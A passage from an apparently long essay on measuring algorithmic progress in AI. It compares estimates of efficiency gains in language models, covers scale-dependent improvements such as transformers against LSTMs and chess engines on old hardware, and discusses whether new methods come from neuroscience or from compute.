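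In the formula, the quality of methods, e^(qt), depends only on the date, which implies that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that, among models that do not use long reasoning, developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. Methods shared by all developers improved only 7.5-fold over the whole sample period.

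*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can bias the estimates. A developer chooses how much data and compute to use partly according to how good its methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' success to the data, so s comes out too large and q/s too small. If instead the best developers use less data because they are already ahead, s comes out too small and progress looks too fast. We can't determine which of these happens from economic logic alone.

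Whitfill's one piece of evidence on the direction of the error is that experiments with fixed methods give an s of about 0.37, whereas the fit to published models gave about 0.04. Since s is in the denominator, a first guess is that the estimated rate is nine times too high. Correcting for this would reduce the headline figure from 2.7-fold progress a year to 1.1-fold. Whitfill does not insist on this correction, because the two values of s could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

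Whitfill also simulated data with a known rate of progress, 45% a year. The fit returned 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact errors depend on how much he let developers differ, so the note does not supply a corrected rate. It does show that a narrow statistical interval around 2.7 would have been misleading. As a remedy, he proposes experiments in which researchers assign the methods or the compute themselves.

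### One scale for many benchmarks

A model's error at predicting text says little about what it can do, and tests of ability wear out quickly. Early models score close to zero on a hard benchmark, and a few years later every new model is close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

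score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Since each model had taken at least four of the tests, the overlaps tie the scales of different benchmarks together. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

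To turn capability into efficiency, they needed to know how much computing power raises a model's score on this scale. They assumed that C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. k has to be estimated from models that share a training recipe and differ only in size. Three such families had enough data, all made by Meta, with four models in each.

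| Family | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. The full range for this factor is 1 to 50. The whole calculation depends on a value of k estimated from twelve models, and because k is in the exponent, the modest difference between 0.12 and 0.20 is enough to turn fourfold progress into 20-fold. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

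They tried other methods on the same collection of scores. Estimating k from every model with known compute gave 2.7-fold progress, which is probably too low, because later models are both bigger and better made, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. A regression on date and compute together gave 20-fold, but bigger runs and better methods arrived at the same time, so a regression has trouble separating their effects. They also looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found a median reduction of tenfold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

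That direct approach can give badly wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. xAI had simply used a lot of compute, and OpenAI had probably had comparable methods for some time. Treating the fivefold difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply an annual rate of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

### Catching up with a level somebody has reached

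The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it, from progress at the frontier, which is how much algorithmic improvements advance the best models at a given amount of compute.

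Catch-up is easier to measure. Scher used data from 2023 to 2025, taking training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then fitted a line through these models. Across thresholds, the median fall in compute was 16-fold a year. A mean weighted towards the thresholds he trusted was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

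A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba fits the fast trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run. When Scher compared the base versions, which lack the extra training for reasoning, their performance was very close.

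The individual slopes vary widely. One threshold showed a twofold fall a year and another almost 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected in the comments that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and a weighted mean of 44, and Shah conceded the point. Shah still thought that a method with such varied results is unreliable, and that later models benefit from training aimed at the benchmarks and from test questions that have leaked into their data. But he agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up.

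By the end, Scher and Shah were not far apart. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached a score of 65 on the index with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach the same score with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah's version of the forecast was 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. The deadline for both forecasts was 29 September 2026. Scoring them requires the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

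Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because developers can train a smaller model on a strong model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Followers also know that the goal is possible, and often roughly how the leader reached it. However, the amount of compute they save may be of little help in predicting the next advance. If the largest run so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce the resulting model with much less compute, but it does not provide a stronger model to learn from.

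The compute requirement function R concerns a level of capability that nobody has reached, so the relevant rate for dating the first AGI is the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier. A 60-fold rate of catch-up is better evidence about how soon a second or tenth developer could follow.

### The price of a fixed capability

Another measure of progress is how fast the price customers pay for the same AI performance falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) gathered current and past prices for running benchmarks. They found that, for frontier models, the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year.

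Part of this comes from cheaper chips and part from companies cutting their margins. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at open models, which any company can download and rent out, so competition keeps prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold a year, which left roughly threefold progress a year for algorithms. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

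Other estimates, based on the price per token (the fragment of text by which companies charge), are much larger. Epoch AI found that this price fell 9-, 40- and 900-fold a year for three different levels of capability, and Scher's own calculation gave a weighted mean of 82-fold. A reasoning model may be cheap per token but use so many tokens that the answer costs more, which is why Gundlach and colleagues used the price of running the whole benchmark instead.

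Even the corrected figure of three is for a different quantity from R. It concerns the computing power needed to run a model, which developers can trade against the computing power needed to train it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold. That trade makes each answer cheaper but the model more expensive to produce. The estimate also comes from few models over a short time.

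*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with similar halving times: 8 months from Epoch AI, 7½ months from *The Price of Progress*, and 6 months from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose 2025 guess was fourfold progress a year. Tadepalli also treats the closeness of the training and price figures as agreement. This closeness deserves only a little weight, because there was no particular reason for the figures to be equal. Epoch AI's figure is about errors on text up to 2023, the figure from *The Price of Progress* is about the running cost of recent open models, and Amodei's is a guess.

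### Data, post-training and longer reasoning

Ho's best guess for total progress in training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He finds this estimate hard to reconcile with the algorithms themselves. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year, training would have become roughly a million times more efficient between them. Their designs differ in several ways, but they are recognisably the same kind of network.

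He thinks better data explains much of the difference. Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they filter it, choose the mixture and generate text for particular skills. For example, DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it was trained to imitate, using only 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute, so the developer seems to have become 30 times more efficient.

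*Algorithmic progress in language models* could not separate better data from better use of data either. This matters less for the crossing date than it might seem, because knowing which data to use is part of knowing how to build AI, and it lowers R as other such knowledge does. Distillation is the exception, because someone must first pay to train the teacher model.

Post-training is a more serious gap in the measurements. Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on it, so no one has a reliable yearly trend. Most existing estimates cover a single step. One, included in Ho's survey of the literature, puts the gain from individual post-training techniques at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times the training compute. The roughly tenfold saving from reasoning models, estimated from science and mathematics tests, is also for a single step. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of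 threefold a year, without a supporting argument.

A tenfold step adds far more to the annual rate of progress if developers find one every year than if they find one every five years. Estimates fitted to data up to 2023 predate the largest step so far. Epoch AI's index offers some evidence that the pace has changed. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year on the index before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Reasoning models set every record from October 2024 onwards. However, the method used to detect accelerations also found one in 38% of simulations where the pace was constant, so this evidence is suggestive at most. It also does not separate the effect of reasoning from other causes.

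The gains also seem uneven. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. Limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. If post-training mostly improves skills with answers that a computer can check, a single rate of algorithmic progress describes some abilities required for AGI much better than others.

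Scher and Shah disagree about whether to count the cost of longer reasoning at inference. Scher took each model's score at its highest reasoning setting and ignored the cost of running it. He argues that a single task usually costs little, and cites a system that produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Someone worried about misuse mostly wants to know whether a model can do the task at all. Shah replied that training compute is no longer a good proxy for total cost, as it used to be, and that running costs matter for economically useful work at the frontier.

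Both are right about their own question. For *R*, learning to reason longer is a real advance, because a model can reach the same level with less training. But it moves part of the requirement to inference, so a forecast that counts the whole saving in *a* and omits inference from the requirement will give too early a date.

### Choosing a rate

Forecasters have combined the evidence into a single rate in different ways. Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, found that most estimates at fixed performance lie between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold a year, and chose 6.3-fold to allow for post-training. Tadepalli took a weighted average of four logarithmic rates and got 2.5-fold a year. He gave half the weight to the fall in inference prices and a sixth each to language-model pretraining, image recognition, and the part of past gains that did not depend on scale, which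 was 9% a year. He was studying whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware, and uncertainty about this combined rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in his answer, more than all the other inputs together.

Averages like this combine estimates of different things. Estimates from pretraining leave out most of what developers have learned since 2023, and estimates of catch-up include savings that are unavailable to the first developer to reach a given capability. Progress at the frontier is therefore probably between 3- and 16-fold a year, which puts a between about 0.5 and 1.2. Whitfill's argument is the main reason to think progress could be slower.

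The intervals below are the sources' own and do not all have the same confidence level.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, as read by Christiano | Computation for a fixed result in six fields | 1.3–1.9× | not given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for fixed accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
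| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a fixed error on text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Least training compute to catch up with a fixed index score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around an overall view of 20× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed benchmark score | 5–10×, of which algorithms about 3× | 1.5–6.8× for algorithms, on GPQA Diamond |
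| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Judgement: all training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Lifland | Judgement: fixed performance plus post-training | 6.3× | not given |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates, half of it from inference prices | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

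## Do better algorithms save the same share of computing power at every scale?

Anyone who uses a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress, whether threefold or 60-fold, assumes that a new method saves the same share of computing power on a tiny training run as on an enormous one. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky checked that assumption against history while criticising a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which the computing power needed for a fixed task halved every two to three years. He argued that this rate has two implications that look false. A language model built only with pre-2017 methods should match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with about twice its compute, because two years is roughly one halving. A program built with 2006 methods should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, because the decade between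 them holds three or four halvings.

The Go example seems especially hard to reconcile with a constant rate. AlphaGo relied on deep neural networks. In 2006 researchers had only just begun to find ways of training networks with more than a few layers, and sixteen times as much computing power would not have supplied the missing methods.

Cotra replied in the comments that she had defined the requirement differently. She imagines giving a large team of good researchers at a given date unlimited money and two to five years, and asks how much computing power their best plan would need if they could invent things along the way. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years early with significantly more compute, and GPT a couple of years early with somewhat more. Her definition is reasonable, but it makes the backtest easy to pass, since a strong team with five years might discover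 much of what the whole field discovered in that time. The function R(K) holds knowledge fixed, as Yudkowsky's version does. Researchers have since run something close to his test on language models.

### Transformers against LSTMs

An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens. Transformers, which began replacing LSTMs in 2017, let each token draw directly on every earlier one and can process all the tokens of a passage at once during training. But because each token is compared with every earlier one, doubling the length of the passage quadruples the number of comparisons.

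*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates where the measured progress came from. The trend that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to published models implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If many small improvements added up to this gain, undoing them one at a time should show it. The paper reports ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These experiments replaced one modern feature at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

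The individual effects were small. Rescaling the network's internal signals after each layer's main computation, instead of before it, raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. An older optimiser (the rule for applying corrections during training) raised it by a factor of 1.67, an older way of encoding word order by 1.44, and an older activation function (the formula applied at each unit) by 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the corrections during training made less than 5% difference.

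These gains can't be multiplied together to get the total. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to an early transformer, predicts that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from four changes made to the transformer after 2017, which together improved efficiency 1.33-fold rather than the predicted 3.55-fold. The researchers suggest that the parts of a modern network are suited to one another, so an old part does more harm there than it did in its original network, like a Model T engine in a modern car. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 1.33-fold figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while in individual training runs the four changes gave a joint gain of 2.7-fold, much closer to the prediction.

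On either reading, the small improvements fall far short of 22,000. The researchers added rough estimates from other studies of the gains from better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network on each token. This brought the total to about 76-fold for small models, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. Some error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and they put this minimum at 1.9 on the usual scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. When they extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, the ratio rose to about 77.

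The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain varies with the amount of computing power used. Most of the other changes were not scale-dependent. The curves for modern and early-style transformers were almost parallel, as were those for the two optimisers.

Yudkowsky's suspicion was right for the GPT-2 backtest, where a factor of two is far too low. One change of design produced a 77-fold gain, which is more than six halvings, or nearly 16 years of progress at one halving every two and a half years. That is a large departure from a constant halving time, even if, as its defenders can answer, the halving time describes an average over many tasks and years.

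### Why the gap widens

Suppose that two methods do equally well at 10^15 FLOP. Above that, the reducible error of the old method falls in proportion to C^(−0.06), where C is training compute, and that of the new method in proportion to C^(−0.09). If a developer gives the new method a hundred times more compute, its error falls by a factor of 100^0.09. To cut its error by as much, the old method needs x times more compute, where

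x^0.06 = 100^0.09, so x = 100^1.5 = 1,000.

The old method needs 10^18 FLOP to match what the new one achieves with 10^17, so the gain is tenfold. At 10^19 FLOP the gain is a hundredfold and at 10^21 it is a thousandfold, although nobody has invented anything in between. In general, if the old exponent is p, the new one is q, and the methods tie at C₀,

gain = (C / C₀)^(q/p − 1),

where C is the compute that the new method uses. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the new method is worse than the old one below C₀, and a developer who tests it only on small models has good reason to reject it.

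The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer (q) and 0.067 for the LSTM (p). This makes q/p − 1 about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The early-style transformer's exponent was already 0.089, so later refinements barely changed it.

All of these curves approach the same floor, so if the fits hold, an LSTM can match any transformer given enough compute. This is a mild case of scale dependence, because the LSTM keeps improving as compute grows.

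### Bigger models or more data

A second scale-dependent improvement came from changing the balance between model size and training data, not the network's design. A transformer's training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Later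 researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the test models, parameters left out of the count, and a warm-up phase that stayed the same length in every run.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes if Chinchilla's formula for the error is correct. Around 10^19 FLOP, Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules recommend nearly the same thing, so following Kaplan wastes almost nothing and a developer comparing the two would have seen no reason to switch. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the paper takes as the level of notable models in 2023, a developer following Kaplan needs 3.7 times as much compute for the same result. At 10^25 FLOP, the same formula gives a factor of about 46.

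The historical effect is less certain than the formula, because for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule the developer followed.

### Reconstructing the progress up to 2023

The researchers combined these results to estimate how much more efficient training had become by 2023, compared with an LSTM.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
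| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share has to be calculated using logarithms. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain. For small models trained with 10^16 FLOP, progress over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that a decade of Moore's law would give.

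The 3,360-fold total depends on a very long extrapolation. The final experiments ran for three days on eight V100 chips, a model from 2017. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. The 2023 level is about 65,000 times higher, so a small error in slope becomes a large error in the total. The researchers varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in each direction. When they kept the curves fixed to the data at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead fixed the other coefficient of each formula, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this range exaggerates the uncertainty because the curves can drift away from the measurements.

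The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in all of these variations, so their importance is better supported than the size of the total. The 88% is still probably too high, because it is a share of the researchers' reconstruction, which leaves out better data and tokenisation. If Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate is right and everything unexplained is equally useful at all scales, the share falls to about 72%.

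The LSTMs may also have been trained less well than the transformers, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. The team tuned the learning rate of both designs with the same care and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the single-layer one they used, but they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. On longer texts, the gap could be wider. The passages were only 128 tokens long, which gave the models little distant context to use, and that is where a transformer's direct access to earlier tokens should help most.

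### Other evidence on scale dependence

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had earlier proposed dividing improvements into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They estimated the transformer's gain from the translation results in the paper that introduced it. The base transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as a rival that used 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times as much. A larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a combination of several older models that used 1.2 × 10^21, or 52 times as much. Their range of 20- to 50-fold is somewhat below the 77-fold extrapolation, but it comes from different tasks and from systems that several teams built separately.

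They also trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. Compute-independent changes together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The changes they had classed as compute-dependent made the smaller models worse and roughly broke even on the larger ones. One would expect this pattern from a method below its break-even point, but two sizes are too few to show how far the gain would rise.

Sanderson and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage at scale to its ability to process tokens in parallel. Parallel processing shortens large training runs, which helps explain why developers could train such large transformers. But it doesn't by itself reduce the number of FLOP, so it can't explain why the transformer's error falls more steeply per FLOP.

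Other groups' results are mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found steeper curves for transformers than for LSTMs, in speech models. Other studies found that changing the architecture or the optimiser hardly affected the exponent. The LSTM may therefore be an unusual case, and we cannot assume that the next design will change the exponent.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the reconstruction understates scale dependence because it gives mixture-of-experts a constant twofold gain. Two studies it cites found gains that grow with compute, one reaching sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. Both support the argument, but they can't both be right about the size of the gain, since the larger one appears at the smaller scale.

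Some gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but eventually harmed large ones, which did best with no filtering. Training models to reason at length may help larger models more. The method rewards successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, and small models trained this way stop improving early. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has measured how the gain from this training varies with compute.

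### A rate that depends on the starting point

Scale dependence also undermines the yearly rates of progress, because they depend on the baseline. Suppose developers spend years training the same design, a mixture-of-experts transformer, with more and more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates how fast their methods would appear to improve. Efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with each larger run. There would be no growth relative to ordinary transformers, over which mixture-of-experts is assumed to give a constant twofold gain.

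In this example R is flat, since nobody has learned anything. With hardware growing at h = 0.7 and a gap of six orders of magnitude, the correct crossing date is 8.6 years away. A forecaster who used the LSTM baseline would enter a = 0.21 into the formula and get 6.6 years. This counts part of the benefit of larger runs twice, once in h and again in a as new knowledge.

This probably affects the rates that researchers have fitted to published models, because compute grew steadily while methods improved. Forethought estimated the effect from an earlier version of the paper, in which the total efficiency gain was 21,400-fold by 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of that slower progress still came from the move to transformers.

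Forethought points out that scale dependence also weakens the inference that future progress would likewise slow by half if compute stopped growing. If different improvements become useful at different scales, runs up to 10^25 FLOP are weak evidence of how many improvements will become useful at 10^30. There could be more or fewer than before.

### Old chess programs on new computers

Chess programs from the 1990s still run, so chess allows the kind of experiment that Yudkowsky only imagined for Go. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes matches between old and new programs on old and new hardware. For a fair comparison, the old machine should run whichever modern program works best on very small computers, with no more memory than the old machine had.

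Modern chess software plays very well on old hardware. In the tests described in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 had an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of about 3,400 under tournament conditions, and still reached about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 personal computer. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. With Stockfish, a personal computer from 1994 could have played at Kasparov's level. The post estimates that hardware was about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude, ahead of what good software needed.

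Old software gains much less from modern hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke fitted a curve in which each increase in compute adds less to the engine's rating than the one before, until the gain approaches zero.

Christiano used these results in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* to compare the contributions of software and hardware. To win the 1995 world computer chess championship, a team with modern software would have needed about a fiftieth of the computing power used by the winner, Fritz. A team with modern hardware could have won for less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on compute. Hardware therefore contributed far more to reaching the 1995 standard, but software contributed far more to reaching the 2015 standard, because the old program basically can't reach it by scaling. Their relative contributions depend on the level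 of play chosen, just as they depended on the level of accuracy for image classifiers.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggested a formula for this. If a program's rating rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and compute grows exponentially, then the yearly gain from better hardware shrinks in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. If better software adds a fixed number of points a year, its yearly gain must eventually exceed that from hardware. He offered this as a rough guess about chess and expected other problems to behave differently.

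Shulman drew a different lesson from the chess results, arguing that new programs also do badly on old machines, so much of what people call software progress is adaptation to bigger computers. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beats old programs given equal resources, except on computers so old that they have too little memory to load it. Stockfish's rating at 1997 levels of compute supports Steiner, at least for chess.

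### How large a fall in R to expect

A new method lowers R by its gain at the scale that AGI needs, but researchers usually measure the gain at a much smaller scale. Suppose that AGI would require 10^27 FLOP with the older of the two methods with exponents 0.06 and 0.09. A test at 10^17 FLOP shows a tenfold gain, so a forecaster who treats the gain as constant puts the new requirement at 10^26. But the gain grows to 10,000-fold at the scale AGI needs, so the correct figure is 10^23. If hardware grows at h = 0.7 and nobody finds any other improvement, the forecast is more than four years too late. If the gain shrinks with scale, as it does for data filtering, the forecaster's requirement is too low, and a method that helps small models may not lower R at all.

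So R(K) need not fall steadily, and larger runs can make efficiency appear to improve even in years when it is flat. Both methods in this example also keep improving as compute grows. Yudkowsky thought people could tell early on that this wasn't true of support vector machines, a standard way of classifying data before deep learning, because extra compute didn't keep making their answers better. If such methods were the only ones known, no amount of compute would be enough, and R would be infinite.

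A requirement for computing power can be finite and still be impossible to meet in practice. In 1960, programmers could have written a program that would play perfect Go by searching every possible continuation. But Go has about 10^170 legal positions, far more than all the world's AI chips could ever search.

If AGI still requires many discoveries of ordinary size, the average rate at which R falls is a fair guide to when AGI will become feasible, because discoveries that come early will tend to offset those that come late. If it requires only one or two more, each as large as the transformer, the date depends mostly on when somebody makes them.

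## Does new knowledge come from studying minds, from experiments or from more computing power?

Yudkowsky's second factor covers both knowledge of cognition, which a neuroscientist might gain by recording the activity of brain cells, and knowledge of algorithms, which an engineer might gain by training fifty networks and keeping the best one. If the next discovery as important as the transformer comes from a neuroscience laboratory, forecasters can't use trends in computing power to predict when it will happen. If it comes from trial and error on large clusters, more computing power will bring it sooner, so they can't treat h and a as independent.

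### What AI has taken from brains and animals

Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, have the clearest origins in biology. From the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called simple responded to an edge at a certain angle in one small part of the visual field. Complex cells responded to the same angle anywhere in a somewhat larger area, as if they pooled the signals of many simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, an artificial network with alternating layers modelled on the two types of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network of similar design to read handwritten postcodes.

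The borrowed idea saves a lot of computation. A layer that slides one 3 × 3 filter across a 224 × 224 image has nine numbers to learn and performs about 450,000 multiplications. A layer of the same size that connects every unit to every pixel has 2.5 billion numbers to learn and performs 2.5 billion multiplications. Even so, the design became dominant only in 2012, when graphics chips and over a million labelled photographs were available to train AlexNet. Its advantage also depends on the amount of training data. In 2020 Google researchers found that transformers with almost none of this built-in structure did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on hundreds of millions.

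Temporal-difference learning came from psychology. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal changes its expectations in proportion to its surprise, the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, extended this to predictions about a sequence of events. Their learner doesn't wait for the final outcome but corrects each prediction towards the next one:

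V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the future reward predicted in situation s, r is the reward received on the way to the next situation s′, γ discounts later rewards, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 50% and, one move later, at 60%. It immediately raises its estimate for the earlier position. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned this way in the early 1990s to play almost as well as the best humans.

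Neuroscience provided support for the algorithm only after it had been invented. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in monkeys fire in a pattern much like the error term in the brackets. Psychology may not have been necessary either, because Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 had already adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of later ones.

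The study of minds contributed even less to the transformer. Engineers developed its attention mechanism to improve machine translation, although the term comes from psychology. The transformer's inventors kept the mechanism because translation scores went up. Scaling laws also came from engineering experiments.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to pretrain the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Its main examples, none of which came from neuroscience, are the transformer, a way of splitting text into tokens, changes to the optimiser and to how signals are rescaled inside the network, and two ways of using chips' memory better.

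A catalogue like this can easily understate what neuroscience contributed, because it starts with models that are already neural networks and covers only what has changed since. The yearly rates of algorithmic progress also leave out these contributions, because they are mostly measured from 2012, when the baseline already included them. If the contributions turned R from infinite to finite, they mattered more than any later improvement, and no measured value of a includes them.

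### The Bitter Lesson and the case for neuroscience

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that methods able to use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In Go, search and self-play won twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers discarded hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

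Sutton argues that researchers have an incentive to build human knowledge into their systems. A research project lasts a few years, during which computing power is roughly constant, so building in knowledge is the quickest way to better results. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously, and the built-in knowledge stops helping and may get in the way. He advises researchers to build in only general methods for finding things out, by which he means search and learning.

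Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" is consistent with his own work on temporal-difference learning. He objects to building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, but a learning rule borrowed from animals is a method for acquiring those contents. His argument therefore rules out much of what people mean by knowledge of cognition, but not knowledge of how brains learn.

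The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had designed convolution too, so human ingenuity had shifted to designing the network rather than disappeared. Sutton grants that vision networks kept convolution. The later success of transformers on images favours Sutton, though people also designed transformers.

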